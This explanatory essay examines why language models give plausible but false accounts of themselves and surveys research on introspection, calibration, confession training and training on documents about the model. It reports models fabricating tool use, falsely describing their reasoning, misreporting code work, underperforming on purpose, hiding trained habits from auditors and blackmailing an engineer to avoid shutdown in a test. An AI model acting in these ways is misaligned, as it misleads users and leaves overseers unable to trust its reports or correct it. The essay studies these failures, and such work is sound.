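This problem grows as models come to know more than the people who supervise them. Askell and colleagues point to proposals in which models help train or evaluate one another. In debate, for example, two models argue for opposite answers before a human judge, who may recognise a flaw that one of them points out even if the judge couldn't have found it alone. The method depends on false answers being harder to defend than true ones, and on the judge being able to follow the arguments, since a judge who can't follow either one will still reward the one that sounds better.

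## Why do models describe themselves plausibly but falsely?

A model's statements about itself are especially hard for a judge to check. If an assistant reports that it tested a program before delivering it, the customer usually sees only the report. The training data are no better guide, because nobody could have described the model accurately before it existed. Askell and colleagues illustrated their doubts about prompting with a statement of this kind, a model's implied offer to book a flight.

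### The flight-booking example

A base model's training data include many conversations about booking flights. The travel agents, fictional computer assistants and airline booking programs in them say they can make a booking, and they can. The data contain no conversation in which this particular model, with whatever tools it now has, was asked to book a flight and answered correctly. Its most likely reply is therefore that it can make the booking, which was true of those speakers but may not be true of the model.

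Newer models are also trained on text about older ones. Some chatbots of 2023 correctly told users that they couldn't search the web, but a 2026 model that repeats this while connected to a search engine understates its abilities. The essay *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* describes the same reasoning about consciousness. A model trained on human text would claim to be conscious because people do, and a model told that it is an AI would copy the conscious machines of science fiction. As the title indicates, the essay's author has come to doubt that this fully explains such claims.

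A prompt that asks for honesty changes less than one might expect. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 conversations in which someone asks for a flight. In 6,000 of them an honest travel agent agrees to book it, and in 2,500 a fictional assistant does. In 1,000, a swindler with no access to any booking system also agrees. In the last 500, an honest person who can't book flights declines. An ideal imitator then declines this often:

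| What the prompt establishes | Matching conversations | Chance of declining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 5% |
| The speaker is honest | 9,000 | 6% |
| The speaker can't book flights | 1,500 | 33% |
| Both | 500 | 100% |

A model asked to be honest is less likely to imitate a swindler who falsely offers to book a flight, but it may still imitate a travel agent who makes the same offer honestly. The offer becomes false when the model repeats it, because the model can't book flights. Once the prompt also establishes that the speaker can't book flights, asking for honesty matters a great deal, because an honest speaker would then decline while a swindler would still make the offer.

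Askell and colleagues' prompt has a related weakness. It described all seven of their models as having a "hazy" memory, although the largest had 4,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the description can't have fitted them all. The researchers themselves define honesty much more strictly. A model that claims 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time, and ideally it should also be honest about its internal state, as far as it has the information.

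### What the author of a prompt can know

Some facts about a model depend on its situation, such as which tools it can use, what today's date is, and whether it will remember the conversation tomorrow. The same weights may run in one product that can book flights and in another that can't, so training can't settle these facts in advance. The people who build the product know them and can put them in the prompt. The prompt then supplies information the training data lacked, as the Kalamang grammar book did.

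Other facts concern the model's workings, such as how often it is right about tax law or how it arrived at its last answer. Whoever writes the prompt usually doesn't know these facts. If a model answers 60% of legal questions correctly in tests, the writer can include that figure in the prompt, and a model that then claims 60% confidence in every legal answer will match its average accuracy. But that doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. The model would have to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and the writer could mark those cases in advance only by already knowing the answers.

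Facts about how a model reached an answer are even harder to supply. Researchers at Anthropic have developed a method for tracing some of the internal steps between a prompt and a reply. Their *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that understanding the results took a few hours of human work per prompt, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Someone writing a prompt could include such findings, and the model could repeat them, but it would presumably repeat them just as readily about a problem it had solved another way.

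### Actions that never happened

It seems easy for a model to report correctly whether it has run a program, because a tool request and its result normally appear in the text the model is continuing. If the text contains no request, the model didn't run anything.

Models have nevertheless made false claims of this kind. In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies AI systems, reported on a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Its researchers questioned the model directly and had other models question it. The model repeatedly said it had run code, though it had no tool for doing so in these conversations. In one case it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers into its answer. A human programmer asked where some numbers came from might truthfully say the same. The laptop claim is what one would expect if the model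 was imitating how programmers describe their work, and it is hard to explain as an arithmetic mistake or a misread tool result.

Anthropic has since tested its models on a problem much like the flight-booking example. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results. (A system card is the report on abilities and safety that a developer publishes with a new model.) One set of prompts called for abilities that the model didn't have. Another referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled blanks.

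On the prompts about abilities, Claude Opus 4.5 avoided making things up 35.1% of the time and the later Opus 4.6 did so 26.0% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 84.8% of the time on these prompts and 93.8% on the prompts with missing material. The earlier models often wrote an imitation tool request followed by an imitation result, as if a database had returned it. Mythos Preview wrote that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

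When a prompt depended on a missing tool, Opus 4.6 made something up in about three quarters of cases, and Mythos Preview did in about 15%. Models presumably fabricate actions much less often in ordinary use, because most everyday requests don't depend on a missing tool.

Models' reports on their finished work have become more honest too. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. This test differs from the one with missing tools, so the 4.6% doesn't mean that Fable 5 fabricates less than Mythos Preview.

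The problem still occurs in real work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists, among its examples of misaligned behaviour, a case in which the model decided to edit an internal research draft to describe an equation as computed and verified. Such a claim can do more damage than an offer to book a flight, because it gives colleagues a reason not to check the work, while a traveller soon finds out that there is no ticket.

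### Explanations of how a model reached an answer

When a model explains its reasoning, readers often can't tell from the text whether the explanation is true. Anthropic's tracing method offers a partial check, and its best-known example is the sum 36 + 59.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, adds 36 and 59 and gets 95 without writing any steps. Researchers found several internal paths working at the same time. One estimated the answer at about 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which 6 + 9 makes 15 and the 1 carries over to the tens.

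Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. The explanations simulate ones that people wrote, which often mention carrying the one. The model had to learn to do the addition internally without such help, because the training data contain no descriptions of how a neural network adds, such as by using a path that estimates the sum to the nearest ten or so.

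The model's explanation gives a good reason to believe that 36 + 59 = 95, and a user could still use it to check the sum. It is wrong only about how the model reached the answer. This failure matters more when the explanation makes an unsupported answer seem justified.

The same researchers asked the model for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. In one version, it said it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the tracing method found no sign of a calculation. In another, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The true value is about 0.755. A reader would see an ordinary calculation that happened to confirm the user's result. Anthropic acknowledges that the tracing method could have missed a real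 calculation, but when the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's "cosine" changed with it.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues found the same pattern without looking inside any model, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added irrelevant cues to multiple-choice prompts, such as worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, or a wrong answer suggested by the user. Such cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points. The models gave fluent reasons for the answers the cues favoured, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the cue.

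The reasoning models that followed did only somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers planted hints in questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

If models borrow their explanations from human writing, that would explain what they leave out. People who write out solutions to exam questions give reasons that bear on the question. Hardly anyone writes "I chose A because the last three answers were A", even when it is true. Because models are trained to follow patterns, a model can learn to be influenced by this one without ever reading a solution that gives it as a reason.

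### Describing one thing and doing another

Explanations are difficult to check because they concern hidden steps, but anyone can count how often a model gives each answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) studied these frequencies in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*.

Researchers told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and ran it 200 times at a temperature of 1. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its answers. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

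Jang and colleagues measured the error by the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|,$$

where $p(x)$ is how often answer $x$ should occur and $q(x)$ is how often it does. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have no answers in common. Always answering A gives ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Over five tasks of this sort, eight ways of asking for one answer at a time had average distances between 0.43 and 0.52. These included step-by-step reasoning and a prompt that named the model's bias. Two ways of asking for a description both scored 0.03.

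A higher temperature can't fix this. On some tasks the most probable answer was more than a million times as probable as the next one. Turning odds like that into 70 to 30 would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's software allows at most 2.

Asking for random numbers had a similar result. Of 200 requests for a random whole number from 1 to 100, 78% produced 42. When the researchers ruled out 42, the model gave 37 just over half the time.

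The gap also appeared when the target was real survey data rather than a distribution specified in the prompt. On 100 questions from American opinion surveys, the researchers had GPT-4o answer as each of 100 invented respondents, and the distribution of its answers was 0.46 away from the real one. When they instead used a single request to have it estimate how Americans had answered, its estimate was within 0.22.

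The experiment isn't a direct test of self-description, because in all these tasks the model described a target, either one in its prompt or a human population, and Jang and colleagues didn't ask it to predict its own answers. It does show that a model can describe a target correctly and still behave quite differently. Anyone who took "70% A, 30% B" as a forecast of the model's next 200 replies would be badly wrong.

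Their comparison of models before and after fine-tuning is more relevant to self-description. On a similar set of tasks, base models from three families had average distances of about 0.2, and their fine-tuned versions had distances of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54. In a fourth family, whose developers have released every stage of training, the distance grew from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over successive stages. Further training on ordinary text and code didn't have this effect on a Qwen model. So if a base model had somehow learned an accurate account of its own habits, each later stage of training would have made that account less accurate, unless the developers updated it as well.

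### Does training reward bluffing?

Imitation may not be the whole explanation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models make things up because their training and their tests reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

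Part of their argument concerns base models. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of valid statements on some subject and $\mathcal E$ the set of plausible errors. They prove that the share of errors in what a base model writes satisfies

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta .$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often the model's probabilities would misclassify a statement in a test where half the statements are valid and half are errors. The last term, $\delta$, measures a kind of miscalibration that is usually small after pre-training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so for people the model has never read about, it can hardly do better than chance. The misclassification rate is then about ½, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so the bound becomes roughly 1 − 1/364 − δ. Nearly every birthday the model gives for these people will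 be wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

The theorem assumes that the training text includes valid statements on the subject. The text includes none about how accurate the finished model is on tax law, so the model is in a worse position than when it is asked for a stranger's birthday. The text also includes many plausible statements about the accuracy of other systems and people, which the model can reuse when describing itself.

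Kalai and colleagues also explain why the problem survives later training. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would lose 0.4 points on average, and the model would score higher by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising models for admitting ignorance, since adding a few special tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

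A model's false descriptions of itself are hard to detect. A rater who asks how a model reached an answer can't look inside the model to check, and may well prefer a clear account to "I have no way of knowing". If a rater sees only the final message, "I ran the tests and they passed" also reads better than "I didn't run the tests". Training on such ratings would reward plausible claims whether or not they are true.

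Some of the evidence fits this explanation better than imitation alone. Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models, which had gone through more reinforcement learning, made false claims about running code more often than its ordinary chat models. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. That would result from a habit of sounding sure, not from simple ignorance.

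But the models of 2021 made things up in conversation before anyone had trained them on ratings, so reward can't be the original cause. A reward for guessing also doesn't determine what the guess will be, since nothing in how tests are scored favours a 2021 MacBook Pro or a carried 1. The two explanations work best together, with reward making a model answer when it should decline, and the training data supplying the words.

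Anthropic's tracing work suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and that signs of a familiar subject switch this default off. For example, the model declines to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. Sometimes a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, and it then makes up an answer. Questions about the model itself may cause the same error, because they involve very familiar subjects such as addition or running a program. This is a guess, since the experiments concerned people's names.

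### Missing records and deliberate falsehoods

Transluce suggested a further cause for o3's behaviour. A reasoning model writes out long private reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI's software removed this reasoning before the next turn. When a user asked how o3 had found a number, the model had access to the question and its own earlier answer but not the reasoning in between. It filled the gap with plausible text, as a base model would.

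If that is right, developers could fix part of the problem simply by leaving the reasoning in the conversation or by stating in the prompt that the model can't see it. But missing reasoning doesn't explain the case of 36 + 59, where the model wrote no private reasoning to remove. It also doesn't explain why o3 claimed to own a laptop when it could have said that it had no record.

A model might also know the right answer and say something else. That doesn't seem to have happened in the cosine example, where the researchers found no sign that the model had worked out the true value and concealed it. But Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more likely to assert things it knew to be false when told to by a system prompt, the standing instructions that a business places before a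 conversation. A prompt asking for honesty could plausibly help here, because the model already knows the truth and only has to report it.

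## What training makes a model's account of itself accurate?

If a model has no accurate account of itself, asking it to be honest can't supply one. Training might, but it could instead teach the model to imitate honesty better. For example, if raters reward modest answers, a model may learn to sound modest about everything, including subjects it handles well.

To show real improvement, a model's reports about itself must match its behaviour on cases outside its training, and must do so better than the predictions of an outside observer with the same data. Suppose a model answers 90% of history questions correctly and 40% of chemistry questions. Developers could train it to report those two figures, and they would stay accurate on new questions. But any other model could learn the figures from the same records. To pass the second part of the test, the model would have to predict which particular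 chemistry questions it will get right, and do so better than another model that had studied all its past answers.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues say, roughly, that a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not. By this definition, "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" doesn't count if the training data included many corrections of the model's multiplication, because another model could draw the same conclusion from that data. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that could correctly identify its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. This didn't require private knowledge, because a different model did just as well when it read the same prompt and sentence. Presumably, strange wording suggests a high temperature to any reader.

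A report that passes only the first part is still useful, since knowing the 40% figure helps someone decide whether to trust a chemistry answer. But developers could get that figure without asking the model, and it would be out of date after the next round of training.

### Predicting which questions it can answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They had each model answer every trivia question in a large set 30 times and counted the correct answers. Then they added an output to the network and trained it to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would be right. This prediction is a simple form of self-description, a number rather than a sentence, but it is easy to check.

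On new trivia questions, the predictions of the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were very well calibrated, matching how often it was right. Each figure in the table is the chance that a question the model could usually answer got a higher prediction than one it usually couldn't, so random predictions would score 50%.

| Questions | After training on trivia | After training on four kinds of task |
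|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86% | 87% |
| Arithmetic | 93% | 99% |
| Last word of a passage | 61% | 85% |
| Python functions | 69% | 88% |
| School mathematics | 62% | 75% |

Neither training set included school mathematics, so both scores on it come from generalisation. The model trained only on trivia did better than chance everywhere, but outside trivia its percentages were often badly off, and mostly too low. The predictions responded sensibly to new information. The model's predicted chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the one in Idaho.

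These results could just mean that the model had learned which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues therefore compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training data. The first model gave itself an average 46% chance of being right on questions that only it answered correctly, and 41% on questions that only the second model answered correctly. The second model gave itself 48% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the first did. The predictions therefore contained some information about the particular model, but the average difference was only about six percentage points.

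They also trained each model on the other's record. The second model learned to predict its own successes better than the first model learned to predict them, scoring 87% against 85% on the measure in the table. The two models predicted the first model's successes equally well.

Later work also offers little evidence that models have private knowledge of their own correctness. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had models from several families predict one another's correctness and found no consistent advantage for models predicting their own. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites research that suggests a reason. A model's internal activity can show whether it will recall a fact, but the activity looks the same whether the fact it retrieves is right or wrong, so the model has nothing to introspect that would reveal the error.

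Models without special training tend to be overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before they tried. All of them overestimated their success, although most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. The overestimate is easier to fix than errors in telling tasks apart, because developers can train a model to state its average success rate. But giving that same estimate for every task wouldn't help anyone choose which tasks to give the model.

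Training a model to judge its own ability can also change that ability, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because the model uses the same weights to solve tasks and to judge how well it solves them. If a model solved half of its tasks before this training and 45% afterwards, it has learned to describe the ability it had before. Developers would have to measure its success rate again after training.

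### Predicting its own behaviour

Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model, so Binder and colleagues asked models only about what they would do. A typical question gives the start of a sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asks what the second character of the model's continuation would be. If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions ask whether the model's next number in a sequence would be odd or even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

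Without training, models did about as well as someone who always gives the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt it hadn't trained on. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained a second model, the outside observer, on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
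|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, so ability alone can't explain why it predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself. More data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, which changed its behaviour on other prompts too. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction, so a memorised description of its behaviour would have stayed the same. Yet its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour only 21.7%.

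Binder and colleagues propose a likely mechanism, in which the model internally works out what it would write and then reads off the second character of that text. A different network can't do this because it would write something else. This mechanism would also explain why the method failed on long outputs. Models predicted the name of the main character in a story they would write, and the sentiment of their own film review, no better than if they had always given the most common answer. Anyone can also find out how a model would continue a sentence by running it.

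The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted a behavior more relevant to honesty, whether a model would change its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on a record of Llama's behavior, predicted it with 76.5%.

Researchers disagree about what such comparisons prove. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, so one may predict itself better for reasons other than introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that introspection requires a model to represent its own internal state as well as do the task. A model that computes "Fuji" and then its second letter may never represent the answer as its own. They also re-examined an experiment in which models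 predicted labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did equally well, so the task hadn't required private information.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports the opposite, that leading models do have privileged access to their own behaviour, although skill on one task doesn't readily carry over to another. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found little sign of such access when it asked models to predict how often they would show certain behaviours. The correlation between prediction and behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.04 when a model saw only an abstract description of the test. It rose to 0.19 with the model's own measured history in the prompt and to 0.24 with the exact questions. But an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 when it predicted the other models' behaviour from the same histories. *Agentic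 Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

That seems right. The clearest successes come from models with special training, on questions they can settle by silently producing a few words.

### Habits acquired in fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues reported in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that some models can describe a habit they learned from fine-tuning, even though no training text described it. According to *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code might state, "The code I write is insecure."

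The model couldn't have copied that sentence from its fine-tuning data, which contained only the code, but the data did imply it. A programmer who read the same examples would reach the same conclusion, so the result doesn't pass the second part of the test. Such an account could still be valuable when nobody has read the data or when the data's purpose is hidden, but models don't produce these accounts reliably.

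In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models' accounts of themselves reliable. They fine-tuned hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, each with a known habit. One version played a car mechanic who downplays safety problems, and another introduced new errors whenever a user asked it to fix spelling. They then trained a single LoRA adapter, a small correction to the weights that works on top of any of these versions, so that each version would describe its own habit when asked general questions about its behaviour. In a second stage, they used pairs of reports to train the adapter to favour accurate ones over invented ones.

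*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), a follow-up, writes the set-up as

$$\theta_i=\theta_0+\tau_i,$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original model's weights and $\tau_i$ for the change that fine-tuning made to them in version $i$. The adapter's job is to get the model to put $\tau_i$ into words. The test is whether it still works on a change that it never met in training.

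AuditBench is a set of 56 models trained to have hidden habits, such as covert loyalty to a government, and not to confess them. An AI investigator, allowed ten guesses per model, identified the habit in 59% of its attempts with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool. An investigator using other tools is a kind of outside observer, and it did nearly as well.

Another model had secretly learned 52 ways to exploit the biases of preference models. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but never reported their shared aim, which was to get high scores. The adapter also exposed seven of nine models that outsiders might have corrupted through encrypted training data. Those seven reported that they would comply with harmful requests but didn't mention the encryption.

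The adapter's worst fault is that it invents habits. Attached to the original Llama, it often produces descriptions of habits from its own training set that Llama doesn't have. This is again plausible but false self-description, now in the style of a confession. In a test for models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of reports from two such models mentioned underperformance, but so did 15.8% of reports from models with other problems. If one model in 100 were underperforming on purpose, a single report of it would be true only about 2% of the time:

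$$\frac{0.01\times0.330}{0.01\times0.330+0.99\times0.158}\approx0.02.$$

The adapter is also better at reporting new habits than existing ones. When Shenoy and colleagues added a habit after training the adapter, the model reported it in 22% to 26% of answers, compared with 8% to 10% when the model had the habit before they trained the adapter. Developers who want an account of a finished model, and not just of its latest update, would mostly need the adapter to report existing habits. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) examines another possible weakness, that the adapter may miss a habit if someone trained the habit into the model with different fine-tuning settings.

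Still, some evidence suggests that the adapter draws on information inside the models. In a smaller Qwen model, adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity of a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. The list was the same for every version, so it can't have contained the answer for each of them. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that their method brings out an ability the models already have, but they don't claim that it amounts to introspection in Binder's strict sense.

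### Explanations checked against the network

People can check a model's account of its habits by watching its output. It is harder to check a model's account of how it reached an answer, such as its textbook explanation of how it added 36 and 59. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used experiments on a network to obtain correct explanations, then trained models to predict the results.

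In one experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: A" at the end, then removed the hint to see whether the answer changed. They trained the model to predict whether its answer would change and what the new answer would be. In another experiment, they ran the model on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The model had to predict whether its answer would switch from France to Italy. They also trained a Llama model of the same size to predict Qwen's results as an outside observer.

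| Explainer | Hint removed | Internal activity replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The figures give the share of predictions that were exactly right. Training improved the predictions greatly, and Qwen predicted itself much better than Llama predicted it. The hint result is especially relevant because reasoning models often leave hints out of their explanations. It differs from the "Are you sure?" result, where the outside model predicted as well as the model itself. One possible reason is that, with hints, Qwen had to predict the new answer as well as whether its answer would change, and it could do so by working out the answer internally.

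A third task suggests that a model's advantage in describing itself comes mostly from similarity, and that being the same model matters little. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to. For example, a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might represent city names. Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions scored 76 out of 100, and Qwen's scored 70. A Llama model almost nine times as large scored between 64 and 74, depending on how the researchers connected the two networks. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model, scored 77. If a close relative can describe the features equally well, developers could use it to explain the original model without changing the original.

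The method already does something like this. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model and had it explain the original, which stayed fixed. The trained copy may behave differently from the original, so strictly speaking it is describing the original rather than itself.

The explanations also depend on the experiments and labels behind them. Software produced the labels for the features, and they contained errors. By one measure, the trained model's descriptions predicted a feature's activity slightly better than the labels did (45.1 against 43.3). Training apparently smoothed out some of the labels' random errors, though it wouldn't remove consistent ones.

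None of these tasks requires the model to explain fully how it solved a problem. Li and colleagues advise developers to check such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### A separate reward for admitting faults

Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward a false report, because a rater may prefer "I ran the tests and they passed". OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that incentive. After answering, the model is instructed to write a confession that lists what the answer should have done, assesses whether it did so, and mentions any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the answer.

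In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its confession, the model admitted that the sentences didn't have the right lengths.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour in a version of GPT-5 Thinking, the average chance that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As worded, that is a share of all answers, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half of its answers and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth.

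Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why the model might not simply deceive the second reward model as well. Let $h$ be the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission and $d$ the chance that it accepts a false denial. Honesty earns more reward when

$$h>d.$$

On a hard programming problem, a model might have a 10% chance of solving it properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so it does better by cheating. If it then admits the trick and shows how it worked, the judge can easily confirm the confession. As long as $h$ is above 50%, confessing is a better strategy than a denial that works half the time.

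An OpenAI experiment supports the argument. In the task about sentence lengths, the same weak judge graded both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to write answers that the judge overrated, but its confessions grew more accurate and eventually reported nearly every failure.

The inequality also suggests where the method will fail. If a fault is so subtle that the judge would accept a denial 98% of the time, and so complicated to explain that the judge would accept an honest explanation only 90% of the time, training rewards the denial. These may be the faults people most need to hear about. Sentence length is an easy case because anyone can count the words once a confession points to them.

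Most of the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its own mistake. A reward for honesty can't make a model report an error it hasn't detected. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer every question on the form honestly and still leave out a problem that no question covers.

Training changed the model's confessions little when it had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say plainly that it had failed, whereas before training it had often said it was unsure. On a test of deliberate underperformance, the trained model's confessions seemed worse. It usually admitted giving wrong answers but often didn't say that it was trying to stay below a score that would have blocked its release.

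It's still unclear whether confessions pass the second part of the test. The confessing model can draw on the internal activity behind its answer, which an outside reader can't see. But Barak and colleagues had not yet checked whether it confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's. If it doesn't, a second model could write the same confession by carefully reviewing the text.

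### Documents about the model

All these methods train the model to report on itself. Developers can also add accurate documents about the model to its training data. These directly supply missing facts that people know, such as who made the model.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on many documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants its models to have. Language models wrote the documents, and a shorter stage of chat training followed. The researchers also tried turning each document into a conversation in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant gives the same information. Models trained on the documents did better on tests of recall and were less likely to invent things about the constitution.

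Their explanation fits the flight-booking problem. A model learns facts about the world mostly from documents. From a conversation, it might learn the fact the assistant gives, or it might learn that the assistant is a character who makes up confident answers to such questions.

The training also changed behaviour. In one test, an AI model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, combined with fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they hadn't merely memorised it.

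In self-prediction training, Binder's models learned to match their reports to their behaviour, whereas here the developers wrote the description first and the model's behaviour moved towards it. Until the behaviour fully matches, the description is partly false. A document stating that Claude never resorts to blackmail would have been wrong in about a fifth of these trials, and a model that recited it would have been repeating what its developers hoped was true.

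Kutasov and colleagues found another sign of this gap. The models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can thus learn about Claude as it might about any public figure, without fully applying what it learns to itself. According to Anthropic's summary of an earlier study, the same technique "sometimes—but not always" implants genuine beliefs.

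Documents also can't describe what nobody has measured, and their figures go out of date when later training changes the model. In Binder's self-predicting model, by contrast, the predictions changed along with the behaviour.

### The same belief in a prompt and in the weights

If documents can change what a model says about itself, a prompt might do the same with less effort. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows a fairly direct comparison. The researchers took six beliefs about oneself from cognitive behavioural therapy, including "incapable" and "capable", and fine-tuned models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, all written from one of the beliefs. The reactions almost never named the belief. The researchers then presented situations with six possible replies, one for each belief, and recorded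 which reply the model assigned the highest probability.

Before training, the models chose each belief 16.7% of the time on average. Across ten models, fine-tuning raised the rate for the trained belief by 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points on kinds of question that the training hadn't covered. Putting the belief in the prompt raised the rate by 6.7 to 21.4 points, with whichever of five prompts worked best. So prompting had much of the same effect as fine-tuning, and it also reproduced fine-tuning's effects on other tasks in 14 of 16 cases.

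The comparison makes the prompts look somewhat more effective than they were, because some of them described the patterns the questions measured. When Wu and colleagues controlled for how closely each reply resembled the prompt's wording, the prompt's effect almost vanished. The effect of training remained when they controlled for resemblance to the training text. Prompting therefore seems to work more by leading the model to echo the prompt's wording, while training on reactions can produce a broader change.

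Training that changes a model's account of itself more broadly doesn't necessarily make that account more accurate. In this case, training didn't change what the models knew. When they had to answer, models with the "incapable" belief got as many factual questions right as models with the "capable" belief. But when "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" models chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often, on questions that both groups could answer.

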